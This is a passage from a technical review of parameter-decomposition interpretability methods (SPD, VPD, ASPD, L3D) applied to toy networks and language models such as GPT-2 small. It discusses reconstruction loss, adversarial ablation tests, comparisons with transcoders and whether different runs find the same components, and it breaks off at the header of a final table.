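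The network has two layers with one attention head each. Each head has query and key matrices, and a value matrix that determines what information the head brings back. To solve this task, the first layer has to let k look back at the marker and record that k came right after it. In the second layer, the final marker looks for the token with this record and copies its identity. This two-step mechanism is called an induction head.

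The researchers allowed SPD 100 subcomponents for each matrix. It used very few of them:

| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 1 | Answer token |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | First marker, and sometimes random tokens |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | First marker |
| Layer 2 query | 1 | Final marker |
| Layer 2 key | 1 | Answer token |
| Layer 2 value | 11, about five at a time | Answer token |

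This matches the expected mechanism. The layer 2 value matrix needs more pieces because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, and a rank-one matrix can only produce scaled versions of a single pattern. The layer 1 key piece seemed to match each token with the position after it, which is how the answer token finds the marker just before it. When the researchers removed the position information from the answer token's query, its attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

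The subcomponents added up to the original weights almost exactly, and the important ones alone reproduced the output with an error (KL divergence) of about 0.0001. The researchers also repeatedly removed the smallest pieces of a singular value decomposition, which needed more pieces than SPD to match the output. The attention patterns differed more from the original network's, with a divergence of 0.002 in the second layer and 0.385 in the first. The training loss covered only the final prediction, so attention could change where it didn't affect that prediction. This may explain the difference, but it also means that the output can match almost perfectly while the network's internal workings differ.

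The induction-head test shows that SPD can find a mechanism in attention layers, where many earlier methods have struggled. It gives little evidence about whether SPD can separate mechanisms that share weights, because the network performs only one task and five of its six matrices needed just one piece. The researchers acknowledged that the true mechanisms of even a toy transformer are hard to establish, and that most of their evidence came from ablations, which SPD also uses to choose its pieces.

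### Networks nobody designed

Almost all of these tasks were modular before training, because the features switch on independently, only a few are on at once, and each has its own output. Success on such a task shows that a method can find separate parts if a network has them. Ordinary text isn't a list of independent features, so the toy results don't show whether a language model has separate parts.

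Fewer experiments test whether SPD splits up weights that form a single mechanism. It correctly treated the identity matrix and the hidden layer's output matrix each as a single block, but these are individual matrices in networks whose other weights do separate. A stronger control would be an entire network whose weights are known to be inseparable. A small arithmetic network might work, if such networks use all their weights on every input. If SPD found many parts in a network like that, we would have reason to doubt the parts it finds elsewhere.

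Wherever SPD split a matrix by feature in these toy models, the features entered along linearly independent directions, so there were never more features than incoming dimensions. The constructions for circuits in superposition exceed this limit. The ping pong network, for example, has 64 circuits in an eight-by-eight matrix, and they are separable only because of the nonlinear steps. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues claimed that parameter decomposition can identify toy mechanisms that "operate on representations in superposition". The experiments support this claim as worded, but it is harder to separate many computations that only nonlinear steps keep apart.

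The compressed-computation model had only one hidden layer of 50 neurons, yet its designers misjudged what it had learned. Other researchers corrected the mistake by rewriting the whole network as one equation and changing a single term. Nobody can do this for a language model with millions of weights, so researchers have to judge its decomposition by how well the pieces reproduce its output, how ablating them affects the model, and whether their roles make sense.

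## Reconstruction tests on trained language models

So far, researchers have decomposed whole language models under all of VPD's conditions only when the models were small. For larger models, they have either used very little text or dropped some of the conditions.

### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which tested SPD on the toy induction head, also used it to decompose GPT-2 small on only two prompts, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball" and "golf". The paper's loss functions swap in random subsets of the decomposed layers, which implies that it decomposed several layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues later described the work as covering a single layer.

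Training on so little text makes it easy for SPD to reproduce GPT-2's output without finding the mechanisms behind it. Most of GPT-2's weights play no part in these two sentences, so SPD can create a few new rank-one pieces in the last layer that output "golf" or "basketball" directly, and then treat almost everything else as unimportant. The researchers often saw the last layer keep too many active pieces, which let the other layers have very few. Swapping in only some of the decomposed layers at a time made this shortcut harder, because an invented piece was not always present and might clash with the original weights around it.

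The final decomposition had 96 active subcomponents, which the researchers described as 99 percent smaller than the whole model. They warned that this figure isn't comparable with pruning results, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still runs and gives every earlier token an equal share of attention.

Three subcomponents stood out. They were in the first layer's MLP, the block of hidden neurons that follows the attention heads in each layer of a transformer. One mattered only for the token "Woods", and the other two only for "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant". To test them, the researchers edited GPT-2 itself. For a piece with patterns u and v, both scaled to length one, they measured how strongly the original matrix W turns v into u and removed exactly that much:

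W′ = W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ

The probability of the right sport fell sharply, while recall of other facts, including 100 generated for the purpose, was largely unaffected. The Kobe Bryant sentence needed two cuts, one for the first name and one for the last, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, while "Tiger" alone doesn't suggest golf. After the cut for Woods, GPT-2 still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

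A rank-one slice that matters for "Tiger Woods plays golf" and few other sentences might not be a counterexample to Ramsey and colleagues' argument that nothing in a network corresponds to a single proposition. A slice that reads the token "Woods" can only matter when that token appears, and it might hold everything GPT-2 retrieves about Woods at that point. To find out, one would have to test other facts about him.

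The fact's location is also uncertain. An older technique, causal tracing, suggested that the Bryant fact could be edited in any MLP from the first layer to the sixth. GPT-2 could still name the sport after the researchers deleted the whole MLP in which editing worked best, so the fact wasn't stored there. The same test can't confirm that the fact is in the first layer, because deleting that layer's MLP ruins the model.

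Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out that no application of SPD, including this one, had measured reconstruction under adversarial ablation. Because the decomposition was trained on only two sentences, it also can't show which pieces GPT-2 reuses on other text, or whether the pieces that are unimportant on these sentences would also be unimportant on other text.

### A whole four-layer model

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own target model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which hold 28 million of those parameters. They did not decompose the other 39 million, which convert tokens into activations and back. They also decomposed a two-layer model trained only on simple stories, and found its components cleaner.

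VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the larger model. After training, 9,972 were "alive", meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 of these (2.1 percent) had an importance above zero, or eight or nine for each weight matrix. The count per layer ranged from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the fourth. A matrix in this model can have a rank of up to 768, so if the decomposition is right, the model needs only about one percent of its available rank at each token.

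The 9,972 live pieces are fewer than the matrices' combined maximum rank of 18,432. If the matrices have full rank, the live pieces can't add up to them, and the remaining weights must lie in pieces classified as almost never necessary. The count is also much lower than in the constructions for circuits in superposition, which are designed to fit in as many circuits as possible. The average is about 415 live pieces per matrix, which doesn't require more mechanisms than dimensions, although some individual matrices may have more.

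### How well the important pieces predict text

A low count of important pieces means little unless those pieces can reproduce the model's behavior. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss on text that the model had not seen in training. This loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The target model's loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 6.7 percent.

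Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so they also reported the share of pretraining compute recovered. This is how far through its own training the target model was when it had the same loss as the decomposed version. For example, 10 percent means the decomposed version predicts text about as well as the target did after 10,000 of its 100,000 training steps.

| What runs | Loss | Compute recovered |
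|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

All the decomposed versions leave out the delta components, which hold whatever the subcomponents miss. The version with every subcomponent at full strength therefore tests only whether the subcomponents add up to roughly the original weights. A meaningless split of those weights would do just as well. This version's result also shows that the compute measure is strict. Because loss falls slowly late in training, an increase of only 0.01 is equivalent to training with 18 percent less compute.

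The versions that keep only the important pieces are closer to what a researcher would want to study. With about 205 rank-one pieces per token, the loss is 2.94 and the typical probability of the right token falls from 6.7 to 5.3 percent. The stripped-down model is clearly worse than the original and performs about as well as the original did after 11,800 training steps. But it still works as a language model, which would be surprising if every token needed all of the weights. The text it generates mostly resembles the original's.

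Two possible explanations for the missing performance matter for the connectionist claim. The target model may get many small benefits from weights that VPD classifies as unimportant, in which case its mechanisms are only approximately separable. Or the decomposition may be imperfect, and a better one might lose less performance with the same number of pieces. These losses can't distinguish between the two explanations.

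Bushnaq and colleagues found only one published figure to compare with theirs. When other researchers replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million directions, the result recovered 10 percent of the compute. After decomposing every layer, VPD recovered 8 to 12 percent using the important pieces alone. It recovered up to 27 percent with random masks, but that is a less fair comparison because those masks leave most of the unimportant weights partly switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues also cautioned that the measure depends on how efficiently each target model used its training compute, which may differ a great deal between GPT-4 and a four-layer model.

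### Attacks on the unimportant pieces

Mechanistic faithfulness requires that removing any combination of the unimportant pieces preserves the output. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the masks that did the most damage across 128 texts at once. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the attacked model gives the same probabilities as the target. A divergence of D means that the attacked model's probabilities for the tokens the target expects are lower than the target's by a factor of e^D, on a geometric average.

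| Steps of attack | KL divergence | Drop in probability (e^D) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 times |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 times |
| 160 | 25.3 | 90 billion times |
| 320 | 40.2 | 3 × 10¹⁷ times |

By comparison, random masks on random subsets of the matrices give a divergence of about 0.24. After 20 steps of attack, the model is damaged but still usable, and its output isn't complete nonsense.

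After 160 steps, the attacked model's predictions are useless. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. An attacked model with a divergence of 25 is much worse, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. The optimizer caused this without changing any piece with an importance of 1.

So the decomposition doesn't meet the condition as stated. Full robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an attack can also add up harmless noise from inactive circuits, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that much more robustness was achievable. They described their optimizer as relatively primitive and suggested that a better one might concentrate on combinations of pieces that are important together on other texts.

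That suggestion matters because researchers who combine explanations of different behaviors would keep exactly those combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for this. The 20-step result gives some reason for optimism and the 160-step result some reason for doubt, but both are limited evidence because neither attack resembles the removals a researcher would choose.

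### How much the predictor could be doing

Another worry is the size of the network that predicts causal importance. It has 540 million weights, 19 times as many as VPD decomposes. About 403 million of these are in its eight transformer layers, whose activations are 2,048 numbers wide. Each layer has 4 × 2,048² = 16.8 million attention weights and 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 = 33.6 million feedforward weights. The matrix that reads the target model's 27,648 activations adds 57 million, and the one that writes an importance for each of the 38,912 subcomponents adds 80 million.

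The predictor also takes a lot of compute to train. VPD trained for 400,000 steps, with 64 passages of 512 tokens per step. That is 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the target model had trained on. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training the predictor alone took about twice as much compute as training the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger target models to need larger predictors.

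A predictor of that size could do some of the language model's work by choosing which pieces to keep. A choice of 205 pieces out of 9,972 could carry up to about 1,400 bits of information, while specifying the next token takes only 16. The predictor also receives the target's activations from every layer, so it has access to nearly everything the target has computed about the answer. It also receives the later tokens in the passage. It needs them because a piece may matter at one token only because a later token attends to that position, but they give the predictor information that the target model lacks at that point.

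The random and adversarial masks guard against this by keeping the predictor from switching pieces off. The losses suggest that they work reasonably well. With only the important pieces, the model's loss is 0.23 above the target's and 0.10 above the loss with random masks. If the choice of pieces encoded the answer, this model should match the target almost perfectly, as happens when researchers train directly on the loss with only the important pieces.

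But the protection is only as strong as the attacks used in training, and a longer attack breaks the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues usually make the predictor between half as deep and twice as deep as the target model, and say they haven't studied this choice as much as some others. Testing a predictor a tenth of the size would help. If it found similar pieces with similar losses, that would make it less likely that the predictor supplies structure the weights lack.

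### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with two types of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder has features that contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts.

Counting parts fairly is difficult because VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, while a cross-layer feature may write to several layers. The researchers therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per MLP reconstruction and active parameters. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD had the smaller rise in loss under all three counts at a given level of sparsity.

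VPD usually learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to match each layer's activations, including details that don't affect the output. VPD processed 13 billion tokens in training and the transcoders processed 500 million, but VPD also had to decompose the attention matrices.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also trained transcoders to match the final output. When several layers are replaced, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or the activations that result from the earlier replacements, including their errors. A researcher can also replace only one layer at a time. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders.

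| Decomposition | In the test it was trained for | In a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests | |

VPD no longer leads when transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained on. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by about 0.23, while VPD raised it by about 0.42. But when the conditions change, the transcoders get much worse and VPD barely changes. For example, transcoders trained on inputs with errors learn to compensate for the errors that earlier transcoders typically make, which introduces new errors when the inputs are clean.

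Bushnaq and colleagues see the stability as a sign of faithfulness, because each VPD reconstruction uses part of the MLP's own computation. They also give a simpler explanation, that VPD's training masks a random subset of the matrices at each step and so covers conditions like those in all three tests. Each transcoder was trained for only one. The comparison doesn't show how stable a transcoder trained on a mixture of all three would be.

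VPD's loss increases are also larger than the 0.23 in the whole-model test, even though this comparison masks only the MLP matrices. The two tests therefore can't have used quite the same conditions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Larger models under looser conditions

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) and applied it to models of up to eight billion parameters. They argued that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the activations can help choose between them. They also wanted a training signal close to the matrix under study, whereas VPD learns only from the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

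ASPD trains an encoder on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. At each token, the encoder activates an average of 32 out of tens of thousands of features. Each feature has two jobs. A decoder uses the active features to rebuild the residual stream, and each feature also switches on one rank-one piece of the weight matrix. If x is the input to the matrix W, ASPD's version of the output is

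ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. The training loss adds the squared difference between ŷ and the true output Wx to the error in rebuilding the residual stream.

ASPD drops two of the conditions that defined the earlier methods. Its pieces don't have to add up to the weight matrix W, and the inactive ones don't have to be removable in any combination. This makes it close to a transcoder. Cao and colleagues show that ASPD becomes a transcoder for a single matrix if the residual stream loss is left out and each piece reads the same direction that determines whether it is active. They used this version, called PD Transcoder, as one of their baselines.

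The tests covered one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. In the first test, a language model received five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick out the fifth. Random guessing would score 0.20.

For the second test, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked one of its features as a target. They subtracted from W the pieces that seemed to affect this feature most, then measured the target's share of the total change in all features. They divided this share by the share from removing the same number of random pieces, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

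| Test | Model | ASPD | PD Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out the odd text | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Editing one target feature | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

With several target features at once, ASPD's editing score on Qwen rose to 11.1. But these ratios make the edits look more focused than they were. On Qwen, only 5.3 percent of the total change from ASPD's edits fell on the target feature, compared with 5.0 percent for PD Transcoder. ASPD's ratio is much better mainly because its random edits were less focused than the transcoder's.

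VPD scored close to chance on both larger models. Cao and colleagues tried to improve its results by adding ASPD's local loss, by adjusting the pressure toward sparsity automatically and by ignoring tokens at which a component's importance was low. Ignoring low importance raised VPD's score for picking out the odd text to 0.53 on GPT-2 small, but no version got above 0.38 on the larger models. However, they used the same weight on VPD's importance loss for all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that this weight usually needs tuning for each model. A single matrix in the middle of a large model may also have so little effect on the final output that VPD has little to learn from. These results are good evidence that VPD doesn't yet scale easily, but much weaker evidence about whether the weights of larger models are separable.

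Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on separability, adding the two missing conditions to PD Transcoder one at a time. On Qwen, its score for picking out the odd text fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the pieces had to add up to the weights, and to 0.22 when the output had to be preserved under random removals of inactive pieces. On GPT-2 small, it fell from 0.54 to 0.45 and 0.18, respectively.

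The most interpretable pieces may describe the activations well without being real parts of the weights, which would fit the older objection that a transcoder can split a linear map into as many pieces as its designers allow. Or the added conditions may have made training harder. Cao and colleagues still think the removal condition has value, but say that adapting it properly to ASPD would take considerable work. Until somebody does this, ASPD's results are weaker evidence against the connectionist claim than VPD's, even though its models are larger and its pieces easier to interpret.

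### A known circuit in GPT-2 small

In the broadest use of ASPD, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. The method used about 32 pieces per matrix at each token, nearly four times as many as VPD used on a smaller model. They then looked for a circuit that other researchers had mapped in 2022 at the level of whole attention heads. The circuit helps GPT-2 predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, a later group uses this to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name.

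ASPD found pieces that fit this account. In one head that detects repetition, a query piece was active on names and a key piece on tokens that follow a name. Removing this pair from the weights eliminated the head's usual attention pattern. Pieces in two earlier heads that signal a repeated name were among the strongest inputs to a ninth-layer head in the group that steers attention away from "John". Removing one query piece and one key piece from that ninth-layer head greatly reduced its attention to the second "John".

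These edits changed GPT-2's actual weights, so they are better evidence than the reconstruction loss alone. But subtracting a piece removes part of a matrix only if the matrix contains that piece, and ASPD doesn't guarantee this. The researchers also followed the existing circuit map from head to head and studied a single prompt, so the experiment tests whether ASPD can fill in a known circuit, not whether it can discover one.

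Some of the pieces were less specific than Cao and colleagues had hoped. ASPD found a piece for "John" in one of the heads that detect repetition, but in the head that copies "Mary" it found only pieces for female and male names in general. Many pieces were active on tokens that follow a name, but only a few of them mattered for the circuit. Cao and colleagues suggested that some of these pieces might result from feature splitting, which parameter faithfulness and the removal condition were meant to prevent.

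## Whether different runs and methods find the same components

If a network's weights separate into mechanisms in only one way, repeated decompositions should produce the same components. If there are several equally good ways, or if the method produces components that aren't in the network, the decompositions should disagree. Cao and colleagues are right that a weight matrix generally has many decompositions, but most of them don't meet VPD's conditions. It is less clear whether only one does.

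### Five runs on one network

Bushnaq and colleagues compared two runs using mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each vector from one run, the researchers found the most similar vector from the other run, then averaged these highest similarities.

Suppose one run finds the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The best match for (1, 0) is (0.8, −0.6), and the best match for (0, 1) is (0.6, 0.8). Both matches have a similarity of 0.8, so the mean is 0.8.

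The similarity between two of VPD's rank-one subcomponents is the similarity of their output patterns u times that of their input patterns v. If both are 0.8, the overall similarity is only 0.64.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer language model five times, changing only the random seed, so any differences between runs come from the decomposition, not the language model. They also trained each type of transcoder with five seeds.

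| What they compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD output patterns (u) | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| VPD input patterns (v) | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| VPD rank-one matrices | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents after grouping | | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | | 0.81 |
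| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | | 0.61 |

Random vectors reach a similarity of 0.13 because each one is scored by its best match in a large set. Components from different VPD runs match much better than that, but the runs are still far from finding the same components. If a rank-one matrix's best match has a similarity of 0.28, that match accounts for only 0.28², or about 8 percent, of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

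The matrix score is close to 0.25, the product of the two vector scores. This suggests that a piece's best matches for u and v usually belong to the same piece in the other run. Otherwise, the matrix score would be much lower.

An average best match of 0.28 could mean that every piece has a poor match, or that about a quarter of the pieces recur almost exactly and the rest don't recur at all. In the second case, VPD would have found a stable core of mechanisms. The average also counts a piece that the model rarely needs as heavily as one it needs on almost every token. Publishing the distribution of best matches, along with how often the model needs each piece, would show which case is closer to the truth.

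Transcoders trained on each layer's activations agree much better than VPD. But when Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output, the target they used for VPD, agreement fell to about VPD's level or below. So the training target seems to matter more than the choice between weights and activations. A layer's activations give a transcoder hundreds of numbers to match at every token, and some of the agreement may concern details that don't affect the output.

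High agreement doesn't prove that the components are correct. Singular value decomposition, for example, gives the same components on every run even when they aren't the network's mechanisms.

### Degeneracy and other reasons for disagreement

Bushnaq and colleagues were uncertain how much weight to give these scores. They thought it quite possible that a network has no single set of true mechanisms, but "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all mechanistically faithful. Their reason was degeneracy, where many settings of a network's weights compute the same or nearly the same function.

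Different weights can give a network the same outputs. For example, if we double all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights coming out, the network's output doesn't change for any input. Weights that lead out of a unit that is always off can also take any value, as in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) cites singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the geometry of weight space affects learning, for the claim that large models have a great deal of this freedom. The paper adds that a network should have even more of it on a small subset of the data, because each subset leaves more of the weights unused.

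VPD keeps the target model's weights fixed, so this freedom can lead to many decompositions only indirectly. Suppose the incoming activations have no component along some direction z. Adding a little of z to one piece's input pattern and adjusting other pieces to compensate leaves the total weights unchanged. The original and altered pieces would count as different, even though they behave identically on real inputs under any ablation.

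Blocks of rank two or more cause another harmless kind of disagreement, because they can be split into rank-one matrices in more than one way. Both pairs of vectors in the earlier example give a perfect split of the two-by-two identity matrix. The outer products of (1, 0) with itself and (0, 1) with itself add up to the identity, and so do those of (0.6, 0.8) with itself and (0.8, −0.6) with itself. If the network always needs the whole identity, neither pair is better. Two runs could then find the same mechanism and still score only 0.64, and larger blocks can give much lower scores.

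If this were the main cause in the language model, grouping the subcomponents should have removed most of the disagreement, because the two pairs add up to the same matrix. Grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32, but the grouping algorithm was not carefully tuned and may have missed many blocks.

Research on sparse autoencoders gives some support to this explanation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many individual features change with the random seed, but the subspaces they span recur. In comparisons with known features, features that spread over the full space reappeared reliably and closely matched the known ones, while features confined to a low-rank subspace did not. The corresponding test for VPD would compare the space that several related pieces cover in each run, without first deciding how to group them.

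The runs might also disagree because training sometimes fails to find the best decomposition. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposed that sparse autoencoders disagree partly because a simple linear encoder chooses poor feature strengths, and training then adjusts the features to fit them. Its method finds better strengths by solving a separate optimization problem for each sample, which substantially improved agreement between seeds on several vision and language models. Better training can therefore remove some disagreement that might look like a property of the network.

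Imperfect training may also explain why SPD's results on the multi-layer toy models depended on the seed.

To support their explanation that many decompositions are equally good, Bushnaq and colleagues would have to show that the five runs are equally good. The main run fails a long adversarial attack, so nobody has yet shown that even one of these decompositions is mechanistically faithful in the strict sense. Their explanation would be more convincing if better-trained runs were more robust but still found different components, whereas closer agreement would make imperfect training the more likely explanation.

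If different runs found different components, the weights would still be separable. The ping pong network's matrix, for example, can be split cleanly by rows or by columns. But a claim that the model used a certain component on some sentence would hold only for one decomposition, because another run might not find that component.

### More capacity, the same number of pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD with different numbers of subcomponents, from about 19,000 to 156,000, or half to four times the number in the main run. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. (The main run's figure of 9,972 comes from a different threshold.) Sparsity and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same, so the extra capacity went unused. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of their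 features.

A transcoder with extra features can replace a broad feature with several narrow ones. VPD's masks make this difficult because they would often switch on several of the narrow pieces at once and make the output too large.

The researchers also matched live transcoder features and live VPD subcomponents between small and large decompositions, counting two as a match if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the features in the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0 percent had more than one match in the large one, which suggests that the large transcoder had split them. For VPD, only 2.7 percent of the live subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

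The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD may score well on this test partly by having pieces that don't recur across runs. A piece must have at least one match before it can have two. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's output vectors have low similarity across these runs. Even between runs of the same size, the average best match for u is 0.48, which is below the threshold. The live count is better evidence against splitting because it doesn't depend on matching.

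But runs that find the same number of components may still find different components. The identity matrix, for example, can be split into many different perpendicular pairs, and the count is always two. The count could also reflect the weights on the importance and frequency losses, if they stayed the same in all four runs. A network with one true set of mechanisms should give a stable count, but a network with many equally good decompositions of similar size could too.

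Cao and colleagues found signs of redundancy when they applied VPD to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. For pairs of pieces, they divided the number of token types that activated both by the number that activated either. VPD's average was 0.44 on Gemma and 0.18 on Qwen, compared with 0.03 for ASPD on both models. On GPT-2 small, VPD's average was only 0.01. VPD also worked poorly on Gemma and Qwen in other ways, so bad training may have caused the overlap. Still, the stable count in the four-layer model doesn't show that VPD avoids redundant pieces in every model.

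### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman and colleagues tried a different way of finding parts of the weights, called Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D). It decomposes gradients instead of the weights.

1. It runs the model on an input and on a second, randomly chosen input.
2. It measures the distance between the two outputs and computes how a small change in each weight would change this distance. The second output stays fixed as a reference.
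3. It tries to rebuild the resulting gradient from a few learned directions in weight space, which the researchers call subnetworks. In the experiments, it kept the strongest 10 percent of the contributions in each batch.
4. It adjusts the directions to reduce the error in the rebuilt gradients.

If the model doesn't use some of its weights on an input, small changes to them don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero. Each L3D subnetwork should therefore be a direction for changing the weights that affects the output on only some inputs. The subnetworks don't have to add up to the target model's weights, and L3D may find a direction or its exact opposite. So, unlike a VPD component, a subnetwork isn't a set amount that you could subtract from the weights.

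On a pentagon model like the one that APD and SPD decomposed, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with directions almost parallel to the correct ones, but left 19 percent of the gradients unexplained. A harder model represented ten features in five hidden units and computed ten different weighted sums of them, so the weights into each output served several features. L3D found ten subnetworks, each mostly for one feature, with an error of 6.4 percent. The multipliers that the researchers read from these subnetworks explained 92 percent of the variance in the true multipliers.

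In another test, L3D decomposed a network that computed the squares of five numbers. With only three subnetworks, L3D covered three of the five functions. With ten or fifteen, each subnetwork still corresponded to a single function, and the error fell. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the matching output, although large moves began to affect others.

The results on real models are preliminary. L3D split one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks, leaving 40 percent of the gradients unexplained. Many of the subnetworks were easy to describe, such as one that continues "Once upon" with "a". L3D's error was lower on a block of an image model, at 23 percent, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret, and 40 percent of them were never active. Chrisman and colleagues did little tuning and did not report whether runs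 with different seeds found the same subnetworks.

L3D also depends on local gradients, which were unreliable in APD when removing a component was a large change. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work well because large models have more weights than they need, and that they might work less well in models trained with a more efficient algorithm.

### Targeted decomposition

Different runs and methods might agree more easily on a narrower task. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only the weights that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask, and left everything else to one high-rank component. They report that this recovers reproducible circuits in language models trained on the Pile, and they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that styles web pages. Reproducible circuits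 for chosen tasks would be evidence that some parts of the weights have stable boundaries, even if a decomposition of the whole network does not.

### Different ways of grouping the same pieces

Two researchers could group the same subcomponents into different mechanisms. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of whether two subcomponents belong together. Mayner tested them on 20 finished decompositions of toy networks, 15 from SPD and five from VPD, and supplied the correct number of groups. The groupings were scored with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and about 0 for random grouping.

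Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity, which compares how two pieces affect the output, would be the best measure, but it scored −0.01. Coactivation, which measures whether two pieces matter on the same inputs, scored 0.99. Two measures that also use information about the weights, full K-FAC and tangent-field similarity, scored 0.25 and 0.21.

The toy tasks probably favored coactivation, because each mechanism belongs to one input feature and the features switch on independently. Pieces of the same mechanism therefore matter on the same inputs, while pieces of different mechanisms usually matter on different ones. On 27 artificial decompositions in which coactivation carried no information about the groups, Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and coactivation scored zero. So the best way to group pieces can depend on how the network and its inputs were designed.

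Mayner then tested the groupings on the four-layer language model, where the correct grouping is unknown. The test kept a limited amount of the decomposition and measured how much the model's predictions changed. With 1,024 groups, grouping by coactivation changed the predictions less than grouping by K-FAC or tangent-field similarity. In one example, the model should continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". The coactivation groups closed 99.9 percent of the gap between the model with everything switched off and the full model, while the groups from the other two measures closed almost none of it.

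These results support the grouping method that Bushnaq and colleagues used, which also relies on coactivation. They don't show whether another run would produce the same pieces, because all the methods grouped the pieces of a finished decomposition.

### Agreement between methods

No published study appears to match the components of two weight decomposition methods one by one in a trained language model. Results on toy models are mixed. APD, SPD and L3D all recover one part per feature in the pentagon model, but APD split the output matrix of the 50-neuron network by feature, while SPD kept it whole. L3D and SPD would probably differ in the same way on the output matrix of the model with ten features and five hidden units. L3D gives each feature its own direction there, although the patterns of the other nine features probably prevent any feature from having a piece that can be removed separately.

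Cao and colleagues ran the closest thing to such a check in a larger model, reusing the sparse autoencoders from their editing test. For a sample of weight components, they found the autoencoder feature that each component affected most and asked a language model to rate how similar the two were in meaning, from 1 (different) to 3 (similar). They then subtracted the average score for random pairs, so zero means the match is no better than chance.

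| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
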